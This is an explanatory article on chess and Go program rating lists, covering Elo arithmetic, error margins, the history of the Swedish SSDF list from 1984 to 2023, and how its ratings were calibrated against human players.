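# Chess and Go program rating lists as long-run records of machine strength

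## What does a rating or a rank say about a program?

Rating lists for chess and Go programs rank the programs by their results. The oldest chess list dates from 1984, when members of a Swedish association began playing chess computers against each other at home and publishing a rating for each machine. Volunteers elsewhere later started their own lists, one of which now draws on almost two million games. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The record for Go programs consists instead of the grades they earned among human players on an online server, and of games in which a human professional gave the program a head start. The chess and Go records span about forty years. How well they show the history of machine strength depends on what a rating or grade means, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

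### The Elo formula

Most chess lists use the rating system that Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts each player's average score per game against the other, called the expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, shows how much follows from this definition alone. If the gap is zero, the players are interchangeable and each must expect half the points. The two expected scores always add up to 1. As the gap grows, the stronger player's share creeps towards 1 ever more slowly, so the curve has the shape of a stretched S. Several curves fit that description. The American federation first used the normal distribution and later moved to the logistic curve:

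expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64.

| Lead in points (d) | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 800 | 0.01 | 99% |

The number 400 only sets the size of a rating point. Each additional 400 rating points of lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

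List-makers use the formula in reverse to calculate a rating gap from a score: d = 400 × log10(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of points scored. An older Swedish list in ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* shows that the chess computer Atlanta scored 69% in 647 games against opponents with an average rating of 1948. That score corresponds to a lead of 139 rating points, which puts Atlanta at 2087. The list gives 2089, and rounding in the percentage can explain the difference.

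An expected score does not separate wins from draws. A player who wins three of every four games and loses the other scores 75%, and so does a player who wins half the games and draws the rest. Both results give the same rating lead over the opponent, although the second player never lost.

### Engines and test conditions

The players on a modern chess list are engines, which are chess programs without a board display. The time control is the thinking time each side gets, for example 40 moves in 2 hours. Pondering is thinking during the opponent's turn. An opening book is a store of opening moves that the engine plays without calculation.

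All of these affect results, so a rating belongs to a program on a particular computer under particular rules. In 1995, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) explained that its entry "Genius 3.0/P90" meant the program Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium processor. Its testers used two computers for every match between PC programs, because two programs that share one machine cannot ponder. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) lists the conditions used by the volunteers of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL): no pondering, general-purpose opening books of up to 12 moves, and a time control equivalent to 40 moves in 15 minutes on one specified Intel processor. The same engine name therefore refers to a somewhat different player on each list.

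### Anchors and pools

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes none of its predictions. A list therefore needs an anchor, a rating or an average that its makers choose and fix to set the level of all the others. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of programs for the board game Hex, used perfect play as its anchor and set it at zero, which was possible because the program MoHex plays small boards perfectly. Chess has no known perfect player, so the makers of a chess list either set its level by convention or take it from another scale.

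The formula is based on a statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that the first beats the second. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) expresses a chess rating as an offset plus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength. The game results don't determine the offset, so it can be chosen freely here too.

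A rating pool is a set of players linked by games, and ratings are comparable only within it. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that "no amount of data" can rank a member of one group against a member of another if the two groups have never met. Some games between the groups may still not be enough. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the basic model gives finite ratings if and only if every group of players has won at least once against the players outside it. If a list's old machines had lost every game to the new ones, the best-fitting gap between them would be infinite.

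A chess program rated 2400 is not necessarily as strong as a human rated 2400. SSDF wrote that games among computers alone give "a relative rating that is just valid among those computers", and it used several hundred games against people to set the level of its list.

Two engine lists can also disagree, and the gap between them can vary with playing strength. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the engine programmer Larry Kaufman compared CCRL with another volunteer list, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT). The two roughly agreed for engines rated near 3500, but for engines in the range of strong human amateurs, CCRL's ratings were perhaps 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributed the difference to the lists' use of different rating software, BayesElo and Ordo. Because the gap varies, adding a constant to every rating on one list would not reproduce the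 other.

### How a chain of opponents links 1984 to 2023

*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a Swedish list dated 24 May 2023, counts 162,991 games by 435 computers and ranks the engine Lc0 0.29.0 first, at 3610. A chess computer from 1984 can be rated on the same scale without having played Lc0, because it played slightly newer machines, which played their own successors, and so on for four decades. SSDF strengthened this chain of games by looking for old programs to run against new ones, and it kept the games of discontinued machines in its calculation.

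Suppose that C scores three points against B for every one it concedes, and B does the same against A. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so C should score nine points against A for every one it concedes, an expected score of 90%, even if the two have never played. Ratings use a logarithmic scale, so the gaps add instead. Odds of 3 to 1 are a gap of 191 rating points, and two such gaps make 382, which also gives 90%.

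Testers can't usefully check a very large rating difference with a direct match. A gap of 1,600 points implies odds of 10,000 to 1, so a tester would need about 10,000 games to expect a single point from the weaker program. SSDF treated matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless. By that rule, connecting two programs 1,600 points apart takes a chain of at least four pairings, and the rating difference between the two ends of the list is the sum of the smaller gaps along such a chain.

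The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that strength is a single number, so that if C is better than B and B is better than A, C is also better than A. Games can violate this with cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as mixtures of an orderly part and a cyclic part, with many cycles among players of middling skill and few at high levels. Chess programmers could deliberately produce a similar effect by tuning an opening book to beat particular rivals, a practice SSDF knew as "killer libraries". SSDF disliked the practice but did not disqualify the games. Instead, it played each program against as many different opponents as possible, including old ones that the programmer had probably never prepared for.

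The other assumption is that gaps add up, and it can fail even when the order of the players is clear. In the example above, C might score 85% against A instead of the predicted 90%. C is still clearly the best of the three, but the direct result corresponds to a gap of 301 points and the chain to 382. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues in its full title that real-world games in general are "transitive, not additive". For a list that covers forty years, this failure is the more worrying of the two because small misfits can accumulate. If each link in a chain of ten overstated its gap by 10 points, the ends would be 100 points too far apart, while every neighbouring pair still looked about right.

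### Error intervals

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of games, and most lists print an interval beside it. SSDF rated Genius 3.0 at 2440 with margins of +54 and −49, meaning its true rating lay between 2391 and 2494 with 95% probability.

The width of a rating's 95% interval depends mostly on the number of games. Without draws, one game between equal players has a standard deviation of half a point, so the average over 100 games has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Near an even score, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error is about 35 rating points and the 95% interval extends about 68 points either way. Four times as many games halve the interval. The margins in the list at ChessBase are close to these estimates. They are +69 and −74 for a program with 100 games, +43 and −42 for one with 267, and +29 and −28 for Atlanta, which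 has 647. Frequent draws narrow the interval further because the results vary less.

Lopsided matches give a less precise estimate of the rating difference. At a gap of 400 points, one percentage point of score corresponds to about 21 rating points, and the interval after 100 games is about 118 points either way.

An early rating can be off by tens of points. SSDF rated the chess computer Mephisto Polgar at 2057 ± 57 after 94 games in 1989. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973 ± 17, which is 27 points below the bottom of the first interval. SSDF did not find this surprising, because with 95% intervals about three machines in a list of 60 are likely to lie outside their limits, and there is no way to know which three. Lc0's 2023 rating of 3610 came from 297 games, which by the arithmetic above leaves a margin of up to about 40 points either way against opponents of similar strength. Its lead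 over the previously tested version was 39 points, about the same size as that margin. CCRL warns readers that a new engine's rating "can often fluctuate a lot".

Measuring a rating to within 10 points takes about 4,600 games between equally strong programs if none are drawn, which is practical only with automated testing. CCRL (2026) reached that precision for Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors, which led its list for fast games on 16 May 2026 with a rating of 3792 ± 10. The margin of error covers only luck in the games. Playing more games does not reduce the shift in a rating caused by an opening book tuned against rivals or a badly chosen anchor.

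### Ranks and handicaps in Go

Long before Elo, Go players had a scale of strength based on handicap stones, which the weaker player may place on the board before play starts. The grades are defined so that the number of stones matches the difference in grade. In *Dan and Kyu ranks*, the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's professional association, starts amateurs at 25 kyu. As they improve, they count down to 1 kyu, then pass to 1 dan and count up to 8 dan. In an example from the British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps*, a 4-dan player gives three stones to a 1-dan player and seven to a 4-kyu player. Between neighbouring grades, the weaker player takes Black, who moves first, and White forgoes komi, the roughly 7 points White otherwise receives for moving second.

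Professionals have separate grades, 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. The British Go Association puts a 1-dan professional at about the level of a 7-dan amateur, and a 9-dan professional where a 9-dan amateur would be if one existed. The eight steps between them cover only about two stones because players turn professional when they are already close to the top, so the grades divide a narrow range. In the old Japanese system, a difference of two professional grades meant only that the weaker player took Black in every game. A program that rises from 1 dan to 5 dan therefore gains four stones on the amateur scale but about one stone on the professional scale.

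The number of Elo points a stone is worth depends on the rating system and the players' strength. The European Go Federation spaces amateur grades 100 points apart, and its formula, which differs from the chess one, gives a 1-kyu player about a 71% chance of beating a 2-kyu player in an even game. The American Go Association's model gives 83%. Strong players also turn a small advantage into a win more reliably than weak ones, so a stone changes the result more often in their games. Grades also lack a common anchor, because countries and servers calibrate them separately, so one country's 2 kyu can be another's 5 kyu.

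A chess match between very unequal players measures the gap in their strength poorly, as the error intervals show. In Go, organisers can add handicap stones until the games come out about even, when each result is most informative, and then measure the gap by the number of stones.

### The records and their dates

SSDF's list, begun in 1984, had passed 40,000 games by the end of 1994, nearly all of them played with people moving the pieces by hand. CCRL and CEGT both started in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, and ran engines on ordinary PCs from the start. CCRL's list for slower games held 1,394,344 games by 3,092 programs in May 2022, and its list for fast games held 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs in May 2026.

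The Go record is thinner and starts later. The online Go server KGS computed ranks for humans and programs in one pool, and the program Crazy Stone held the rank of 5 dan there in January 2012. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that data from before programs played on KGS is poor. Programs seldom entered human tournaments, he explained, and so had no ratings. Games in which professionals gave programs handicap stones provide a second series, on a scale that does not depend on the server. Both series come from the years before DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, without a handicap in May 2017.

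## How did the Swedish list rate chess computers from 1984 to 2023?

The Swedish list first appeared in *PLY*, a Swedish computer chess magazine that Johan Enroth founded in 1979. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* treats the group around the magazine as the forerunner of the SSDF association. SSDF dates from 1984, when it took over *PLY* and the journalist Göran Grottling compiled the first rating list for the magazine. Grottling ran the list until 1990, followed by Thoralf Karlsson. Lars Sandin succeeded Karlsson as chairman in 2013. By then *PLY* had been defunct for 15 years and the list was published online.

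SSDF described its procedure in a set of questions and answers that Grottling posted to an internet newsgroup in July 1995.

### Playing the games

SSDF had no laboratory, so members played the test games with their own computers or with new models that manufacturers lent them. By the end of 1994, 132 people had contributed games, some with a single game and one with 5,770, about a seventh of the total. The busiest tester of 1994 played more than 700 games that year by running three at a time on six computers.

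He needed so many because of the time control. Each side had 40 moves in 2 hours, the pace of serious human tournaments, and SSDF counted only games played at this speed. The first 40 moves could therefore take four hours, and a standard match between two programs was 20 games. *The SSDF Rating List, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives the later rules, which allow another hour for every 20 moves after the fortieth.

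Every few weeks the test organiser telephoned the testers, collected their results and planned the next matches. The testers' equipment limited the variety of opponents he could give each program. For example, a match between Mephisto Vancouver, a dedicated chess computer with its own board, and the PC program MChess Pro needed a tester with access to both.

A single match gave only a rough estimate of the gap between two programs. After 20 games between equal programs, with no draws, the 95% interval for the rating difference is about 150 points either way. SSDF had once thought 40 games a lot, but by 1995 it knew that 40 games seldom settle which of two computers is better. It warned that two equal programs might score 28–12 in one series and 12–28 in the next. That example was exaggerated, since equal programs produce a score at least that lopsided, in either direction, in only about one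 series in 60. The warning was still sound, and by 2020 SSDF's usual match had grown to 40 games.

The list's rule against pairing programs more than 400 points apart did not last. The full match results that Sandin and Haworth published for July 2020 include a 31–0 win by Komodo 9.1 over Chess Tiger 2007, a program rated 533 points lower. The Elo formula predicts a score of 29.6 out of 31 for a gap of 533 points and 30.7 for a gap of 800, so a 31–0 result does little to distinguish between gaps of those sizes.

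Testers also played games out for longer than human masters would. SSDF refused the short draws that grandmasters often agree to, because strange things could still happen in a computer game. Gunnar Blomstrand, one of its more productive testers, usually continued until one computer evaluated its own position at −10 or worse. SSDF accepted resignations from programs that could resign.

SSDF relied mostly on trust to keep out false results. It accepted results only from members, turned away anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess, and required testers to keep written records. *PLY* printed the tester's name beside every result. Several people usually tested the same program, so SSDF could compare their scores and would have been suspicious of a 1984 machine that beat a leading PC program 15–5. This comparison worked less well for machines that only one or two members had.

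### Turning results into ratings

Lars Hjorth, a member of the association, wrote its rating program. The program used Elo's formulas to calculate each computer's rating from its opponents' average rating and the points it scored against them. The opponents' ratings were calculated in the same way, so a new match could also change the ratings of computers that hadn't played in it.

Stephen Pribut's *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ* (1995) reprints the list of 14 April 1995, with this line at the top:

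| Program and computer | Rating | + | − | Games | Won | Oppo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius 3.0 Pentium 90 MHz | 2439 | 52 | 47 | 226 | 72% | 2277 |

"Won" is the share of points, and "Oppo" is the opponents' average rating. The plus and minus columns give a 95% interval of 2392 to 2491, slightly narrower than the one in SSDF's own example for the same program.

The list also gives the score of every match below the ratings, so readers can check a rating by hand. Genius 3.0 had played 15 opponents. Six of the matches had 20 games, three were slightly longer, and the other six had 13 games or fewer. In total, it scored 162 points in 226 games. By the Elo formula, that score puts it 161 points above its average opponent, at 2438, which is one point below the printed rating.

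Averaging the opponents' ratings is a shortcut that becomes less accurate when those ratings are far apart. Suppose a program plays half its games against an equal and half against a program 400 points weaker. It should score 50% against the equal and 91% against the weaker program, or 70.5% overall. The formula converts 70.5% into a lead of 151 points over the average opponent. The true lead is 200, so the program's rating comes out 49 points too low. If the second opponent is 400 points stronger instead, the rating comes out 49 points too high. SSDF's policy of finding varied opponents exposed the list to this error while protecting it from another, although the 400-point rule limited the effect.

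A computer needed 100 games to appear on the list. In early 1995, SSDF counted 41,088 games by 136 computers but printed only 59 of them. It had removed 68 old models to save space, and nine had not yet reached 100 games. SSDF still counted their games, which it said helped keep the list stable.

SSDF told readers to attach no significance to rating differences of 10 to 20 points, and it insisted that magazines quoting a rating also give the number of games and the margin of error.

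### Complaints and replies

In 1995, SSDF answered several complaints, including one about "killer libraries", opening books tuned against particular rivals. SSDF tolerated them because it expected protests if it disqualified the games. Its remedy was to test programs against a wide range of opponents, and the entry for Genius 3.0 gives an idea of how well that could work. If a tuned book had earned the program five extra points in one of its 20-game matches, its total score would have risen from 162 to 167 and its rating by about 19 points, no more than the differences SSDF told readers to ignore. A book tuned against four or five leading rivals could have raised the rating by several times as much.

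When a program came with more than one opening book, SSDF used the tournament book. It doubted that openings mattered as much as programmers believed, but it knew that any other choice would bring complaints after a bad result. In its last years it ran several of the leading engines with books by outside authors. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* names a free book by Sedat Canbaz for Lc0, and describes Rebel 16.2 and its book by Jeroen Noomen as a "strong combo".

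SSDF also counted repeated games. A tester who saw two programs replaying an earlier game let them finish, and SSDF said that a program which kept losing the same game "has but itself to blame". It added that repeats hardly mattered statistically, since a program was as likely to repeat a win as a loss. This argument is only partly right, because a copy of an earlier game adds no new evidence, so the real margin of error is wider than one calculated from the total number of games. A tuned opening book also makes a program more likely to repeat wins than losses.

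Other readers thought it unfair that some PC programs ran on faster processors than others. In 1993 and 1994 about half of the PC testers had a 486 processor at 33 MHz, and the other half had one at 50 or 66 MHz. Testing every program on both would have halved the number of games behind each rating, so SSDF reserved the faster computers for the programs it expected to be strongest. Hiarcs 2 ran at 33 MHz although it had just won the world championship in Munich.

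SSDF put this handicap at 35 to 40 points, which matches the April 1995 list. Chess Genius 1.0 rated 37 points higher on the faster processor than on the slower one, and MChess Pro 3.12 rated 40 points higher. SSDF estimated that Hiarcs 2 would have reached 2250 at most on the faster processor. It took this as proof that it had chosen correctly, because the three rivals it had favoured all rated higher. The lowest of them, MChess Pro 3.5, stood at 2288 in April. But the margins of error, about 46 points for Hiarcs 2 and 29 for MChess Pro 3.5, were too wide to show which program was better.

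SSDF was less concerned about small differences between PCs. It grouped the 50 and 66 MHz processors together because it estimated the difference at no more than about 7 points. It also cited chess programmer Kathe Spracklen's estimate that doubling the memory a program uses to store positions it has already analysed adds about 7 points.

SSDF depended partly on companies for what it could test. It started late on Fritz 3.0 in 1994 because the publisher, ChessBase, had not sent the program. SSDF would have needed about ten original copies to supply 15 to 20 testers, more than it could afford. In 1995 it still had not tested the TASC R30, an expensive chess computer that neither the manufacturer nor any Swedish shop would lend, so readers could not assume that the list included the strongest machine on the market. SSDF later tested a version of the R30, which is rated 2274 in the July 2020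 list, level with the best program on a 486 PC.

### Automatic testing

Testers had to copy every move from one computer to the other by hand until November 1994, when SSDF began automatic tests. Christian Donninger of Vienna had made it possible for two PCs to play each other unattended. A blog post on rating lists, *SSDF* (2012), describes the later arrangement, in which a cable connected two computers and each program used its own opening book.

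Only a few members could test this way at first, because it took two PCs, but SSDF reported a dramatic increase in its capacity to test PC programs. It assured the other testers that they would still be needed. Dedicated chess computers needed someone to move the pieces throughout the life of the list. In 2023 SSDF published a rating of 3177 for the Revelation II Anniversary Edition, the strongest dedicated computer it had tested, after 100 games played by hand. Automation therefore let PC programs reach the list faster and accumulate games more easily than dedicated computers.

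SSDF's yearly number of games rose after 1994 and later fell. It had averaged about 3,700 games a year up to the end of 1994. When ChessBase reported on the list in January 2003, the total had passed 90,000 games by 250 computers, an average of about 6,100 a year since early 1995. The total reached 153,481 games by 391 computers in July 2020, an average of about 3,600 a year since the ChessBase report, and SSDF added fewer than 2,900 during 2023. With automation, testers no longer had to play the moves by hand, but each game still took hours, so lists with shorter time controls could collect games far more quickly.

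### The year-end leaders

The table shows selected year-end leaders. The ratings for 1984 to 2019 come from the long list of July 2020, in which Sandin and Haworth put all 391 computers on one scale. The last three rows come from *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-01-06* (Sandin, 2022), *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022) and *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023).

| Year | Leader | Processor | Rating |
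|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1637 |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000, 12 MHz | 1831 |
| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 Turbo Kit | 6502, 16 MHz | 1997 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2142 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486, 50–66 MHz | 2237 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2341 |
| 1998 | Fritz 5 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 2464 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | K6-2, 450 MHz | 2614 |
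| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2764 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2812 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2923 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600 (four cores), 2.4 GHz | 3194 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3245 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3338 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | Ryzen 1800X (eight cores), 3.6 GHz | 3397 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3525 |
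| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3578 |
| 2022 | Lc0 0.28.2 | 3060 Ti graphics card | 3575 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 |

The leader changed along with the hardware in many of these rows, most visibly in 2008, when the top rating rose by 271 points.

The ratings in the table are not always the ones people read at the time. In April 1995 the Mephisto Amsterdam was rated 1926, 95 points above its rating in the table, and Genius 2.0 was rated 2342, 105 points above. Most of the difference arose because SSDF lowered the whole list by 100 points in August 2000. The Super Constellation's rating often appears as 1631, including in a reader's congratulations to SSDF on the list's fortieth anniversary. That figure is well within the 18-point margin around 1637.

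The last rows are also on a slightly different scale from the earlier ones. Stockfish 10's rating fell from 3525 in July 2020 to 3502 in December 2023. The table therefore shows a gain of 61 points from Stockfish 10 to Lc0 0.29.0, but the gap is 84 points on the December 2023 list, which rates both.

Second-hand tables can hide such changes of scale. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) took its leaders for 1985 to 2019 from a Chess.com video, copied by hand because its compilers found the data in no other form. Many of the original lists survive, though they are scattered. Chess for All Ages' *Early Computer Chess Ratings* (2015) found one in a newsgroup post of November 1990, and the Chessprogramming wiki links to dozens from 1994 onwards. Checking against them matters most for the final years. One online table lists Lc0 0.26.3 as the leader in both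 2022 and 2023, but SSDF's own lists rank that version fourth in December 2022 and sixth a year later, behind newer versions of the same engine.

### The last list

The list of 31 December 2023 covers 164,540 games by 440 computers. Lc0 0.29.0 led with a rating of 3586, four points ahead of Stockfish 16, which was new to the list. This lead was weak evidence that Lc0 was stronger, because Stockfish's rating had error margins of +50 and −48 after only 200 games, and the two engines had drawn their 40-game match 20–20. The same was true a year earlier, when Lc0 0.28.2 led two versions of Stockfish by one point.

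By then the association had lost two long-serving contributors. It dedicated the July 2020 list to Tony Hedlund, who had kept its database of test games since 1997, and the January 2022 list to Guy Haworth, who had co-written its reports for the journal of the International Computer Games Association. Its hardware was also ageing. It still used the Q6600 processor, on which Deep Rybka 3 had led in 2008, and a reader asked under the last list whether SSDF might replace its newer Ryzen with a processor about four times as fast.

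Some accounts say that SSDF discontinued the list on 31 December 2023. Sandin gave no sign of this in the commentary he posted a few days later. He called the latest list the last of 2023, said that Stockfish 16 was still early in its testing, and looked forward to seeing the top ratings change as the programs played more games. SSDF is not known to have announced a closure, so it may have decided to stop or may never have finished another list.

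## How were the Swedish ratings tied to human players?

SSDF set the level of its list using results from ordinary tournaments in which chess computers played rated Swedish players. As a simplified example, if the computers in those events average 2050 on the list but score only 50% against people who average 2000, the list is 50 points too high. SSDF then subtracts 50 points from every computer's rating, including those of computers that have never played a human. This adjustment, called calibration, leaves the rating gaps between computers unchanged.

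The level needed frequent correction at first. The wiki article *SSDF* lists these changes, which it takes from the association's own history:

| Year | Lowering of the whole list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49 points, then 23 more |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 points |
| 1987 | about 3 points |
| 1988 | about 18 points |
| 1989 | about 70 points |
| 2000 | 100 points |

All the recorded changes were downward, and those before 1990 add up to about 180 points. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), the chess statistician Jeff Sonas reprints a statement by Thoralf Karlsson that may partly explain this. Karlsson wrote that SSDF had sometimes discarded its older games against humans because it believed people had learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. If so, the remaining games would have given the computers lower ratings.

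The overall level of the Swedish list stayed fixed from summer 1991 to August 2000, based on 337 tournament games against people from 1987 to 1991. Without draws, that many games fix an average level to within about 37 points either way, and draws narrow the margin a little. The age of the games was a bigger problem, since programs kept improving and SSDF found it harder and harder to arrange meaningful games against people.

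Even in 1991 the list matched only the Swedish scale. In its 1995 questions and answers, SSDF put American ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones. Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, a post on a computer chess forum, quotes a later edition with almost the same passage but a gap of 50 points. A Swedish rating of 2200 would therefore have converted to an American rating of 2350 using the first edition and 2250 using the later one. SSDF added in both editions that the gap was perhaps larger below 2000 and smaller above, so adding a single constant would not have converted one scale into the other.

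### The 100-point cut of August 2000

Laight had started the discussion by asking whether Chess Tiger could deserve its SSDF rating of 2696, when only 11 people had a higher rating from FIDE, the world chess federation. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, replied that the two kinds of rating were unrelated. If monkeys played only other monkeys, he said, some could easily have ratings over 2800. Laight answered that SSDF had connected its computers to the human pool through tournament games. This was true, but the newest of those games were by then eight years old.

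Karlsson conceded the following August that the best programs on the latest hardware did not do as well against humans as their ratings on the list seemed to predict. SSDF had no new games of its own against humans, so it used Chris Carson's compilation of recent tournament games between computers and people with international ratings. Calculations from these games suggested that the list was about 100 points too high, and SSDF lowered every rating by that amount.

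According to Sonas, this correction was based on about 100 games played from 1997 to 2000 against people whose average FIDE rating was below 2400. The only events with really strong human players were Dortmund 2000, where the program Junior played, and the Dutch championship of the same year, where Fritz played. Both programs ran on different hardware from SSDF's, so Karlsson had to estimate the effect of the difference. With 100 games, chance alone gives the 100-point correction a margin of error of roughly 55 to 70 points.

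Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, made a separate estimate from the same compilation a month later. He used 168 games by 30 combinations of program and hardware, all but one known to run on processors of at least 200 MHz. The programs won 78 games, drew 60 and lost 30, scoring 64.3% against people whose ratings averaged 2419. Koroljow calculated that a single program rated 2542 would have produced this score. Using only the opponents' average would give a lower figure, about 2522, because it ignores the spread of their ratings, from 2035 to 2795.

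Koroljow then tested how much luck could have affected the result. He assumed an average rating for the programs and a spread around it, drew random ratings to match, and had a computer simulate the 168 games a million times. He rejected an assumed average if it made the real score of 108 points too unlikely. When he assumed that all programs were equally strong, the averages he did not reject ran from 2504 to 2579. He called this a 95% interval, but his own check shows that he cut off about 5% at the lower end, and the upper end is equally far from 2542. By the usual convention, this is a 90% interval, and a 95% interval would run from about 2498 to 2586.

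This estimate of 2542 fits the lowered list better than the old one. After the cut, SSDF's leaders on roughly comparable processors were rated about 2460 (Fritz 5 at 200 MHz) and 2610 (Fritz 6 at 450 MHz). Before it, both would have been above 2542. Some programs in Carson's games, however, had the advantage of several processors. Karlsson and Koroljow also drew on the same collection of games, so the agreement isn't independent support for the cut.

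### A wrong level and a wrong spread

Karlsson named three possible causes of the error: differences between Swedish and international ratings, people learning to play against computers, and "some kind of 'spreading effect'" in a list of games among computers. He did not know which was responsible. The cause matters because subtracting a constant corrects ratings that are all off by the same amount but doesn't narrow gaps between ratings that are too wide.

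Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, had argued in May that the rating gaps between programs were too wide. When another forum member wanted to lower the whole list by about 200 points, Tomic replied that the top programs were rated too high compared with people and the bottom ones too low. He attributed this to the programs having much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books, and the same weakness in strategy. A program that calculated a little further than its rival therefore beat it consistently, but that advantage mattered less against people, who differed from both programs in many other ways.

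He illustrated this with steps on a grid. Two steps in the same direction take a program two units from its starting point, but one step forward and one sideways take it only 1.41 units away. Programs that improve in a single skill therefore move apart faster than players who vary in several. This is only an analogy, since it doesn't connect distance on the grid to the chance of winning a game.

Boak (1999), in *Odds of ratings drift being 196 poinys off of Fide ratings?*, had described how such an error could grow. Each generation of programs calculates better than the last and takes rating points from it, but barely improves in strategy. After several generations the newest program has a much higher rating, but a strong human can still beat it by the same strategic means as before. Another forum member thought one could calculate the error to within 50 points. Boak and Hyatt disagreed,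 because no statistical theory gives the error without new games between programs and people.

Tomic's remedy was to replace the 400 in the rating formula with a smaller number, perhaps 200 to 300, when calculating gaps from games between programs. With 300, every gap shrinks by a quarter. The following invented example compares this with a constant correction:

| Program | List rating | Rating against people | List minus 100 | Gaps shrunk by a quarter around 2200 |
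|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1800 | 1900 | 1700 | 1900 |
| Middle | 2200 | 2200 | 2100 | 2200 |
| New | 2600 | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 |

Subtracting 100 points corrects the new program's rating but doubles the error in the old one's. Shrinking the gaps between ratings corrects all three, but it requires knowing a point on the scale that is already right and the factor by which to shrink the gaps. Tomic proposed finding this factor by fitting it to games against humans at both ends of the list.

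The smaller number also gives readers a worse prediction of games between programs. The new program scores 91% against the middle one, but the shrunk list puts them 300 points apart, and the standard formula predicts only 85% for that gap. That prediction would be right against a human rated 2200, but it is too low against the middle program. If the gaps between programs really are wider when they play each other, one list cannot predict both these games and games against humans with the same formula.

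A federation can compress its rating scale for human players in the same way. FIDE published a proposal by Sonas to compress the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000, so that a 100-point gap in the old range would become 60 points. A program list that matched the ratings of weak human players before such a change would no longer match them.

In 2000 SSDF lowered every rating on its list by 100 points, including those of the late 1980s machines whose games against Swedish players had set the old level. For those machines, the cut was correct only if people had since become that much better at beating them, or if Swedish ratings ran about 100 points above international ones. If neither was true, the cut corrected the ratings at the top of the list but made those at the bottom too low.

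### Evidence from games against people

Koroljow's simulations test the average level of the programs' ratings but provide almost no information about their spread. He assumed in turn that the ratings were identical, spread over 200 points and spread over 400. The interval for their average hardly changed, with the lower end staying at 2504 and the upper end rising from 2579 to 2595. Most of the games fell on the nearly straight middle part of the Elo curve, where the total score depends mainly on the average rating. His sample also had no machines from the 1980s, so he could not test whether the ratings at the bottom of the list were too low.

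A comparison over several years is more useful. Sonas calculated the performance rating of top computers against people, meaning the rating that would predict their results, for three periods. The last column of this table adds the approximate rating of SSDF's leader at the end of each middle year, on the lowered scale:

| Period | Performance against people | SSDF leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 2444 | about 2340 (1996) |
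| 1998–2000 | 2647 | about 2595 (1999) |
| 2001–2003 | 2709 | about 2760 (2002) |

The leaders gained about 420 points on the list, while top computers gained 265 against people. Replacing the 400 in the formula with about 250, which is within Tomic's range, would make the two gains equal. The list was also below the human results at the start and above them at the end, which fits his argument. But the computers in human events were often different programs on different hardware, and most of the shortfall came in the last period, when people may have been learning. The table supports the view that the list's spread was too wide, though 250 is only a rough guess at the right factor.

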